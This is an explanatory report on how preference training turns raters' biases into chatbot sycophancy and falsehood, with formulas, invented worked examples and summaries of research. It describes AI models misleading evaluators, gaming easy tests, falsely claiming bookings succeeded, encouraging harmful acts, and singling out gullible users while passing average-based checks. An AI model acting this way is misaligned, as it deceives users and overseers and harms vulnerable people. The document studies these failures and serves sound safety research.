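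This is a good defence of the raters, but reasonable choices can still produce misleading data. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers, each with one warm answer and one plain one. In 90 pairs, both answers are correct, and raters choose the warm one in 54. In the other ten, only the warm answer is wrong, and raters notice this in seven and choose the plain one. The raters mostly chose the correct answer when only one was correct, and their preference for warmth was harmless in the other pairs, but the warm answer still won 57 of the 100 comparisons.

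Preference labels don't record why an answer won. A system trained on these 100 labels, with no way to check facts, would learn that warm answers are slightly better and would apply that to the ten wrong ones too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the same concern about agreement. When most users in a dataset are right, raters have good reason to prefer answers that agree with the user, but a model trained on those choices may learn that agreeing with users is good in general.

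## How do ratings become the reward a model is trained on?

Preference training first turns people's choices into scores for answers, then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Both steps have short formulas, which show how a slight preference among raters, whether for pleasant falsehoods or for the truth, can become a strong tendency in the chatbot.

### From choices to scores

The usual way to get scores from choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Here it works like Chatbot Arena's strength scores, but scores individual answers instead of whole models. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, apply it to chatbot answers in a form equivalent to this:

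P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

P(A beats B) is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B for the same question. The scores r(A) and r(B) are the answers' rewards. The logistic function, σ, turns any number *t* into a probability, and *e* is about 2.718. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is 1 higher wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is 2 higher wins 88%.

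The formula can also convert a win rate into a reward gap. If A wins 60 comparisons out of 100, the gap is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. The formula uses only the gap between rewards, so adding five points to every answer's reward would not change the predicted win rates.

Developers can't collect votes on every answer a chatbot might give, so they train a reward model to estimate the scores. According to Rafailov and colleagues, they often start with a copy of the chatbot after supervised fine-tuning and add a layer that outputs a single number. For each preference label, training then reduces this quantity:

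−ln σ(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer))

The training loss is large when the reward model scores the rejected answer well above the chosen one, and close to zero when the reverse is true. The calculation uses the question, the two answers and the rater's choice, but no information about whether either answer is true.

### From scores to answers

The next step adjusts the chatbot to earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Without the penalty, the chatbot could drift towards answers unlike any that raters judged, where the reward model's scores are unreliable, or give the same few high-scoring answers repeatedly. Training tries to maximise:

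average reward − β × D

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's answer probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The number β (beta) sets how costly it is to move. The best possible result has an exact formula:

p_new(y) = p_start(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Here, *y* is a possible answer to a question, p_start(y) is the probability that the starting model gives it, and p_new(y) is the probability after training. The answer's reward is r(y), and exp(t) means *e* to the power *t*. Z is the sum of p_start(y) × exp(r(y) / β) over all possible answers. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

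Rafailov and colleagues show why this is the best result by rearranging the quantity that training maximises. For any chatbot, it equals β × ln Z minus β times the divergence between that chatbot and p_new. Training can't change β × ln Z. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the chatbot matches p_new, so no chatbot can do better than p_new.

Z cancels out when we compare two answers. The odds of A against B after training are the starting odds multiplied by exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β), so a β of 0.1 multiplies the reward gap by ten. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising text. Their method trains the chatbot directly on the labels, without a separate reward model, but it is designed to reach the same formula. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that the value of β means little on its own, because doubling every reward has the same effect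 as halving β.

### The honey answers in numbers

We can now follow the two honey answers through training, using invented numbers. Suppose that a rater notices the error in the warm answer with probability *d*. Raters who notice it choose the correct answer 90% of the time. Those who miss it choose the correct answer 40% of the time, because they slightly prefer the warm one. The correct answer then wins with probability:

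0.9 × d + 0.4 × (1 − d) = 0.4 + 0.5d

This falls below half when *d* is below 0.2. The last column of the table assumes that β is 0.1, the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, and the reward model has learned the exact gap.

| Probability of noticing the error (d) | Comparisons the correct answer wins | Its reward minus the warm answer's | How often the trained model gives it |
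|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | −0.41 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 55% | +0.20 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 65% | +0.62 | 99.8% |

When *d* is 0.1, the reward gap is ln(0.45/0.55), or about −0.20. Dividing by β gives −2.0, and exp(−2.0) is about 0.13. The trained model therefore gives about 0.13 correct answers for every warm one, so about 12% of its answers are correct. It gives the warm, dangerous answer in the other 88% of its replies, although raters chose that answer in only 55% of comparisons.

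Training also amplifies a modest ability to detect errors. If half of the raters notice the mistake, the correct answer wins less than two-thirds of comparisons, yet the trained model gives it almost every time. Rafailov and colleagues want preference training to have this effect because a model should know about a misconception that half of people believe, but shouldn't repeat it in half of its answers. In the honey example, training does this only if the detection rate is above 0.2.

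That threshold depends on how strongly warmth attracts the raters who miss the error. If they chose the correct answer only 20% of the time, rather than 40%, it would win a majority only if at least 43% of raters noticed the mistake. Hosking's crowdworkers caught at most 9% of the errors in assertive text and 57% of those in cautious text, so real detection rates could plausibly fall on either side. (Those figures come from a different task, so we can't simply insert them into the formula.)

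The amount of amplification also depends on β and on the starting model. With a β of 1, the trained model would give the correct answer 45% of the time, as often as raters chose it. If β were 0.1 but the starting model already gave the correct answer 99% of the time, training on the same biased labels would lower that only to 93%. Biased ratings are therefore unlikely to do much harm if the chatbot already answers the honey question correctly almost every time. The risk is greater on questions where its answers vary.

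As with majority votes, adding raters wouldn't fix a shared bias. If *d* is 0.1, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the 45%. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies the same reasoning to raters under stress but presents no data showing that distress shifts ratings.

### Why warmth may be easier to learn than correctness

The table is based on a reward model that learned the right gap for this question. In practice, the model's training data may include no comparisons about honey, so it would have to generalise from other questions. Warmth looks much the same in answers about honey, tax and car repairs, so a reward model can learn from comparisons on all of these subjects that warm answers tend to win. Recognising a wrong answer, however, takes different knowledge in each subject.

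For example, the warm answer won 57 of the 100 invented comparisons at the end of the last section. A reward model that could detect warmth but not errors would learn a reward gap of ln(57/43), or 0.28, in favour of warm answers. If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer before training, and β was 0.1, the trained chatbot would give the warm answer 94% of the time, including on the ten questions where it is wrong.

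If the reward model could also recognise the errors, it would learn from the same labels that raters prefer the correct answer seven times out of ten when the warm one is false. The trained chatbot would then almost always answer those ten questions correctly. Good labels therefore aren't enough if the reward model can't detect what the raters were responding to.

*Reward Bias Substitution* makes the more general point that many reward functions can fit the same comparisons, so the comparisons can't always distinguish an irrelevant feature from a relevant one. It also argues that correcting one bias can push training towards others. For example, penalising exclamation marks might produce a chatbot that flatters people in calmer prose.

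A reward model might still detect the honey error more reliably than the raters do, because it usually starts out as a language model trained on a great deal of text, probably including medical advice about babies. Labels from raters who caught other errors could train it to use that ability when scoring answers. We can't tell from the formulas whether it will learn to reward accuracy or tone.

A reward model can also inherit preferences from the language model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares how reward models rank words related to different values. Those built on Meta's Llama leaned towards agency, which is close to what this literature calls competence, while those built on Google's Gemma leaned towards communion, which is close to warmth. The underlying language models already had the same leanings. A reward model's preference for warmth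 may therefore come partly from the language model rather than from the raters.

### Testing reward models with matched answers

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested how reward models and people respond to five features that shouldn't win a comparison by themselves: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it with more of one feature, then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites. Because both answers had been rewritten, accidental changes in wording were less likely to explain a difference in scores.

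The researchers made 100 pairs for each feature. The sycophancy pairs were answers to questions that expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" Three people judged each pair, and the majority verdict counted. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs, because the questions were about language technology. Paid participants in the United States and Britain who had passed a screening test for AI tasks judged the other features.

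The researchers gave the same pairs to four reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data. On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They chose the longer, padded answer 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. They chose the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, which is close to chance, while people chose it only 20.9% of the time.

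The reward models matched people much better on lists, which both chose in nearly nine pairs out of ten. People chose the sycophantic answer about half the time, and the reward models chose it about as often or slightly less. But the reward models and the human majority still disagreed on 40.6% of individual sycophancy pairs, not far below the 50% we would expect if one side had chosen at random.

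The human verdicts on sycophancy may have been close to random. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate of 74.1% for these pairs, counting a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two-thirds. Three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75% on that measure. So the even split may mean that people had no consistent preference, in which case no reward model could have predicted the majority well. The questions were also matters of opinion, so choosing the agreeable answer didn't mean choosing a false one.

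The researchers examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork data to find out where the reward models' preferences came from. When only one answer used a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The researchers suggest that reward models exaggerate such imbalances. In the matched pairs, answers with more of a feature tended to get slightly fewer human votes (an average correlation of −0.12) but more wins from a reward model (+0.36). These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because the researchers didn't train a reward model from scratch on balanced data to see whether the preference disappeared.

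The researchers tried to correct the reward models with further training. They took training comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add that feature to the rejected answer, and trained the models to prefer the original winner. For sycophancy, they added 500 examples in which the flattering answer was rejected. The table shows the effects in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

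| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

The correction clearly brought the reward models closer to people on vagueness and jargon. Average disagreement across the five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Disagreement over sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, but the confidence interval for the change includes zero, so the rise could easily be chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute it to overcorrection, because the reward models already chose sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did before the correction. They count any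 departure from human choices as an error, though a developer who cared about accuracy might welcome a reward model that chooses flattering answers less often than people do.

### When training amplifies agreement

In the honey calculation, there were only two possible answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when a chatbot can agree with a user's false belief, or correct it, in many different ways. In the notation used above, training changes the probability of agreement by:

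p × (1 − p) × (M_agree − M_correct) / Z

Here, *p* is the probability that the starting model agrees with the user. M_agree is the average of exp(r(y) / β) across the starting model's agreeing answers, and M_correct is the same average across its corrections. (Shapira and colleagues use β for what is 1/β here.) Training increases agreement exactly when M_agree exceeds M_correct. The change is close to zero when *p* is near 0 or 1, so a confident starting model offers some protection.

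If β is large enough that training changes the model only slightly, the condition is simpler: agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. Shapira and colleagues trace this gap to raters. When the Bradley-Terry model fits people's choices perfectly, the gap equals the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correction. When the fit is imperfect, raters' lean towards agreement guarantees such a gap only if it is large compared with the error in the fit.

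Flattering answers can win most comparisons and still earn a lower average reward than corrections. In another invented example, nine in ten flattering answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Flattering answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but the absurd ones score so badly that the average reward for flattery falls slightly below that for corrections. With a very large β, training would slightly reduce flattery. With a β of 0.1 and a chatbot that starts out equally likely to flatter or correct, training would nearly eliminate the absurd answers and produce an ordinary flattering answer 98% of the time. Stronger training, with a lower β, can also turn an increase in flattery into a decrease if a few corrections earn exceptionally high rewards.

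These results assume unlimited data and perfect training, so Shapira and colleagues also tested real reward models. They used questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Three public reward models, trained on human comparisons, scored the answers. The agreeing answers had a higher average reward than the correcting ones for roughly 30–40% of the questions.

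The researchers had another model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers produced more agreement on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and more correction on the others.

However, the agreeing answers may have differed from the corrections in other ways. The researchers generated the agreeing answers with an instruction to support the user, and the corrections with an instruction to put accuracy first. They didn't control for length or emotional tone, and they acknowledge that the reward models may have partly favoured an encouraging style. The experiment therefore can't separate a reward for warmth from a reward for agreement. The reward models also had at most about 7 billion parameters, and companies often use larger ones. Some of the questions had no right answer, including one about the chatbot's favourite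 colour.

Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because raters who share the user's misconception will favour answers that match it. If so, Anthropic's 2022 crowdworkers, who rated replies in their own conversations, would be a riskier source of labels than OpenAI's contractors.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts a penalty from the reward for agreeing answers, equal to β × ln(M_agree / M_correct) when M_agree is larger and zero otherwise. In the honey example with *d* at 0.1, the penalty is 0.20, which cancels the warm answer's advantage. The chatbot would then give the correct answer half the time, as it did before training, so the penalty prevents harm without improving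 accuracy. To apply it, a developer would need to know that the user was wrong and reliably recognise agreement, even when an answer only hints at it. They didn't test this penalty, though they cite earlier work in which a simpler one reduced sycophancy.

### Replacing raters with AI judges

Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports using feedback that doesn't come from people, such as written rules or oversight by other models, because it might avoid raters' biases. Some developers already use language models to compare answers. But these models can favor agreement more than people do. When Bharadwaj and colleagues gave their matched pairs to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the models chose the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

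People's even split may reflect indifference, but the judges' lean is too large for indifference to explain. If a developer trained a reward model on labels that favoured one of two answers 80% of the time, the gap between their rewards would be ln(80/20), or 1.39, and the formula would make the chatbot almost always give the favoured answer. The three judges date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

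AI judges share some other weaknesses with human raters. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reviews evidence that AI judges favour longer answers, as reward models do, and that fake references and rich formatting sway both judges and people. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes earlier work in which judges preferred eloquent but less accurate answers and justified the choice by praising the style. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) includes a benchmark that tests AI judges for sycophancy, a preference for assertive wording, and biases related to length and formatting.

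There is less evidence about warmth itself. *JudgeProfile* (2026) includes one pair of answers that 21 language models and seven people compared. All seven people found the first answer warmer and the second more direct, as did every model that reported a difference. Fifteen of the 21 models preferred the warmer answer overall, while the people preferred the more direct one by four to three. A single pair with such a narrow human majority can't show how often people and models differ. The warmer answer was also cut off in the original dataset, and nearly all the models judged it more detailed, which may be why most of them preferred it.

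## What has training on human approval done to chatbots?

In several experiments, training chatbots to win approval made their mistakes more convincing or led them to make more false claims. But the most striking results come from simulated raters or flawed set-ups. When critics corrected one of these experiments, the same kind of training made a model much more accurate. In the clearest case from a real product, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days in April 2025 because it flattered people. None of this evidence isolates the effect of warmth.

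### More approval, no more accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared small models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote code, which counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem (34 on average).

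The researchers trained the reading model with two rewards, one that imitated people's judgments of answers to this kind of question and one that came from votes on Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments to do the same for programming. In a pilot study, people typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

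People then judged the outputs without knowing whether the model had produced them before or after training. For the reading task, 35 people hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The programming students weren't lay raters, and the readers needed time more than expertise, since few people can read a passage of that length in three minutes.

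| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Judgments that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' real accuracy barely improved. The figures for accepted wrong answers cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so they aren't due to a change in which questions it failed. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

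Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes obvious. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it made up, such as economic statistics, was more believable. The programming model's wrong answers became harder to read, so the students had to rely on running tests. One such program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's attempt at the same problem, but it passed every test that the evaluator wrote.

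### Letting the model read the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code behind this study and found that during training it cut off each story at 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Using GPT-4o to check, they estimated that the remaining text was too little to answer the question in about 86–88% of cases. The reward models received none of the story.

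The model usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so training could only improve how convincing the argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model ended up answering almost every multiple-choice question with the same letter.

They then corrected one of the three experiments, the reading task that used a general reward model trained on human preferences. They gave both the model and the reward model the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept Llama 3.1 but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text was a large part of the problem.

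Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design, because human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help, and that the paper never mentions the restriction. Real raters often do lack information, as with the honey answers. But a developer would normally make sure a chatbot could read the document it was being trained to answer questions about.

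Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, so the correction shows that preference training can improve accuracy, but not whether people still became worse at spotting the remaining errors. Suppose evaluators had accepted wrong answers at the rates Wen found with the Chatbot Arena reward. Before training, 51 of 100 answers would be wrong, and evaluators would accept about 24 of them. After training, 28 would be wrong, and evaluators would accept about 20. They would accept fewer wrong answers in total, even though they would catch a smaller share of them.

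The programming result has held up better. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but they didn't test what happens without those limits. The reward also came from two automatic tests, so the result is only indirect evidence about training on people's preferences.

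InstructGPT is an older example of training that seems to have made a model more truthful. Ouyang's team reported that InstructGPT made up information missing from a source text about half as often as GPT-3 did (21% against 41%). But InstructGPT had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, which GPT-3 hadn't, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the ratings.

### A shop assistant trained to satisfy customers

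The largest increase in false claims appears in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which uses scenarios set in an imaginary online shop. The paper borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for its truth. A customer sees the prices of three products and asks a chatbot which one has a particular feature. The chatbot has a list of the products' features, but the customer can't see it.

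The ratings used in training came from a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, not from people. It played the customer and chose between pairs of conversations. The trained models came from an earlier paper by the same group, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The table shows how often one of them, Llama-3-8B, claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted.

| Chatbot's information about the cheapest product | Claimed it had the feature, before training | After training |
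|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The trained chatbot was more likely to say yes whatever the truth, and the gap between the first and third rows shrank from 76 points to 30. As with raters who accept every answer, the first row looks like an improvement only if we ignore the third.

A simulated evaluator gave more than 80% of the trained model's replies the top satisfaction score, which Liang and colleagues describe as a 48% increase. Misleading language became more common too. Empty rhetoric, meaning fluent text with no substance, rose by 39.8%. Unverified claims rose by 55.6%, and paltering, the use of true statements to give a false impression, rose by 57.8%. (These appear to be percentage points.)

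In one example, a customer wanted a television with an OLED screen. Before training, the chatbot explained that the first two sets didn't specify a panel type and that the third was LED. After training, it answered that the first two could offer deeper blacks and more vibrant colours. It left out that their panel type was unknown, which the customer needed to know.

A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, counted these kinds of misleading language. People only checked its labels, and they hardly agreed with one another about what counted, though o3-mini matched the majority verdict 70–90% of the time. The figures in the table are more reliable, because comparing a claim about a product with a list of features is easier than deciding whether a sentence is empty.

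Liang and colleagues also tested whether training had made the model forget facts about the products. They asked it multiple-choice questions and used the probability it gave each option as a measure of its internal beliefs. After training, the chatbot's claims depended much less on those probabilities. The researchers conclude that training mainly stopped the model from reporting the truth, rather than making it confused about what was true. Answers to a different kind of question are an imperfect measure of belief, but the result suggests that a chatbot could pass a knowledge test and still mislead its users.

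The shop is an extreme case because the simulated customer couldn't see the feature list and had almost no way to catch a false claim. In the honey calculation, the detection rate would be close to zero. Real shoppers learn the truth when the parcel arrives, but they may have rated the chat before then.

In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues also tested their chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service after deciding whether to buy and again after learning whether the product met their requirement. The table compares a chatbot trained on immediate satisfaction with one trained on ratings that reflected simulated outcomes.

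| Measure | Trained on immediate satisfaction | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

Buying nothing counted as a benefit of 0, so customers of the first chatbot would have done better on average if they had bought nothing. Yet they were as satisfied as the other customers until they learned what they had bought. This is good evidence that immediate ratings from real people can miss bad advice. But the experiment didn't include the original, untrained model, so it doesn't measure how much harm the training did.

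The effects were also smaller outside the shopping scenarios. On two other sets of scenarios, one about various kinds of advice and one about politics, the four kinds of misleading language that Liang's team counted rose by roughly 4 to 10%. On TrustLLM, a general test of trustworthiness, the trained model's average score for avoiding made-up information went from 0.44 to 0.43, almost no change.

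### Pleasing some users and not others

Developers don't have to pay for users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and can keep collecting them after a chatbot is released. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on this kind of feedback, again from simulated users. Micah Carroll, who jointly led this work, also helped write the critique of Wen's study. In that critique, he and his co-authors accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, but doubt that Wen's results show how strong that incentive is in practice.

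In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and received an error message that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate it badly if it mentioned the error. After training, it often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In simulated therapy sessions, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence when users wanted support for them. The original model had gone through safety training and seldom behaved in these ways, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of further training.

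The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from hints in their descriptions that they were gullible or dependent on it, and behaved well with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's. A developer who looked only at averages would therefore have missed the problem.

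The simulated users were written to reward bad behaviour in these situations, so the experiment shows how such feedback affects a chatbot in training but doesn't measure how often people give it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they had no real users, and argue that even a small minority of users giving such feedback would be enough to cause harm. They expect paid annotators to be harder to exploit individually, because the chatbot usually has no information about them. Anthropic's 2022 crowdworkers would be an exception, since they revealed something about themselves in the conversations they rated.

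These experiments show that training on approval can reward falsehoods. None of the three groups varied warmth, so it's unclear whether the training favours warm falsehoods over others. Wen's trained model argued better, the shop assistant made more optimistic claims, and Williams's chatbot lied about bookings. Some of these replies were probably also more pleasant, but the experiments didn't separate tone from content.

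### The GPT-4o update

On Friday, April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. By Sunday, the company had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable and had changed the model's hidden instructions. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated chatbot complimented people excessively and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions.

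The update included changes to ChatGPT's memory and to how recent its data was, and it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had good reason to want this feedback, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. It says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

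An invented example shows how one extra reward could have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and user feedback scores the flattering one 0.5 higher. If *w* is the weight given to user feedback, the candid answer's overall lead is 0.3 − 0.5*w*. The last column is based on the same assumptions as the honey calculation: β is 0.1, and the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer.

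| Weight on user feedback (w) | Candid answer's lead | How often the trained model gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 62% |
| 1 | −0.20 | 12% |

The main reward favours the candid answer by the same amount throughout. The chatbot's behaviour can change without either signal getting worse, which may be why each part of the update looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

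Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. But OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. None of the tests it required before a release checked for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users in the trial liked it, and later called that decision wrong.

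That trial was a poor safeguard against this problem. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the chatbot. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a model that flatters them more will do well both in training and in the trial. The testers were more useful because they judged whether the behaviour matched the company's principles, not only whether they enjoyed it.

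OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, says the company had adjusted the chatbot's default personality and focused too much on short-term feedback. It also says OpenAI already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models. The second post, published three days later, describes a new reward based on those ratings and puts more emphasis on the combined effect of the changes. The update therefore used the ratings in a new way, though the ratings themselves may not have been new.

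This is the best evidence that the problem occurs outside the laboratory, but it isn't a controlled experiment. Several changes happened at once, and OpenAI called its account an early assessment. It didn't publish results for a version without the new reward, which would show how much of the sycophancy came from user feedback. Nor did it report in either post whether the updated model made more factual errors. The case is therefore much better evidence that training on approval can increase flattery and agreement than it is evidence about accuracy.

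### Complaints that GPT-5 was cold

OpenAI faced the opposite complaint in August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT and many users found it cold and asked for the old model back. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. It then made GPT-5 friendlier, adding small touches such as "Good question", and said that sycophancy had not increased in its internal tests. In November it released GPT-5.1, which it described as warmer by default.

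GPT-5 seems to have flattered people less than GPT-4o did. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a comparison by Kirgis and colleagues, who had a language model play the user in long conversations with both chatbots. A second model scored each reply for overt praise and other sycophancy, on a scale with a maximum of 3. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o averaged 1.66 and GPT-5 averaged 0.78.

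The people who complained may have missed this flattery, but also GPT-4o's friendliness or its familiar way of writing. OpenAI had also taken away a product they were used to, without giving them much choice. Complaints come from people who feel strongly, so they don't show what most users preferred.

Still, OpenAI's response shows that demand for warmth can affect a chatbot without acting through a reward model. The company heard that users wanted a friendlier product and deliberately made one. If its internal tests were right, the change added some warmth without adding sycophancy, though outsiders can't check this from the company's statement.

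### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Newer chatbots still side with users too readily, and how readily depends on how people access them. Klem and Peters tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash through both their public websites and their application programming interfaces (APIs), which let software send questions to a model directly. The difference matters because 96% of the 113 sycophancy studies in a recent review mainly used APIs.

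They used posts from the same Reddit forum as Cheng's team. For 1,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, GPT-4o assessed whether each chatbot's reply validated the user, softened its criticism, or accepted the user's description of the situation without question. Gemini told one user, who had mocked a boyfriend for not knowing a television programme, that they were not at fault, and added a "tiny" warning.

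These replies aren't always a fault, since a considerate friend might also soften criticism. A fourth test gives clearer evidence of sycophancy. Klem and Peters presented each of 1,000 disputes twice, once from each side, with instructions to say whether the person asking was in the wrong. A chatbot that clears both people is agreeing with whoever asks, because the two verdicts conflict regardless of who was right.

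Sycophancy was generally more common on the public websites than through the APIs. In the largest difference, the odds of a sycophantic reply were 7.56 times as high on the website (95% confidence interval 6.22 to 9.20). If the rate through the API were 40%, for example, the rate on the website would be about 83%. DeepSeek was an exception in the fourth test, where it cleared both sides in 43% of disputes on its website but 82.3% through its API. Kirgis and colleagues had also found the reverse pattern for GPT-4o, which averaged 1.98 through the API and 1.66 in ChatGPT.

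Klem and Peters suggest that hidden instructions on public websites, which often ask for a warm and supportive manner, may explain why sycophancy is usually higher there. They didn't vary those instructions, and the websites may also differ in their safety systems or model version. If they are right, some of the sycophancy the public sees comes from instructions added after training, and better ratings alone wouldn't remove it.

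Their results also can't show whether chatbots have become more or less sycophantic as companies have changed how they use feedback, because they compared ways of reaching finished products, not the same model before and after preference training. Even a ranking of the companies would depend on the test. In earlier research that Klem and Peters describe, Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a test of agreement with users' factual claims and the least sycophantic on a test of how models respond to personal conflicts.

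## Does making a model warmer make it less accurate?

Five chatbots made more mistakes after researchers trained them to write more warmly. On ordinary factual questions, their error rates rose by about seven percentage points on average. The training used no ratings, so it tested the effect of warmth separately from that of people's approval. But in a later experiment, small models lost about as much accuracy when trained on similar conversations with no added warmth, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from warmth and how much from the extra training.

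### Rewriting answers to sound warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, started by selecting 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly. The conversations contained 3,667 answers and were spread evenly across factual questions, advice, creative writing, technical help, refusals and other requests.

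GPT-4o rewrote each answer to sound like the user's closest and most supportive friend. The researchers told it to use empathy, reassurance, informal language and words such as "we", without changing any facts. They compared 50 rewritten answers with the originals to check that it had followed these instructions.

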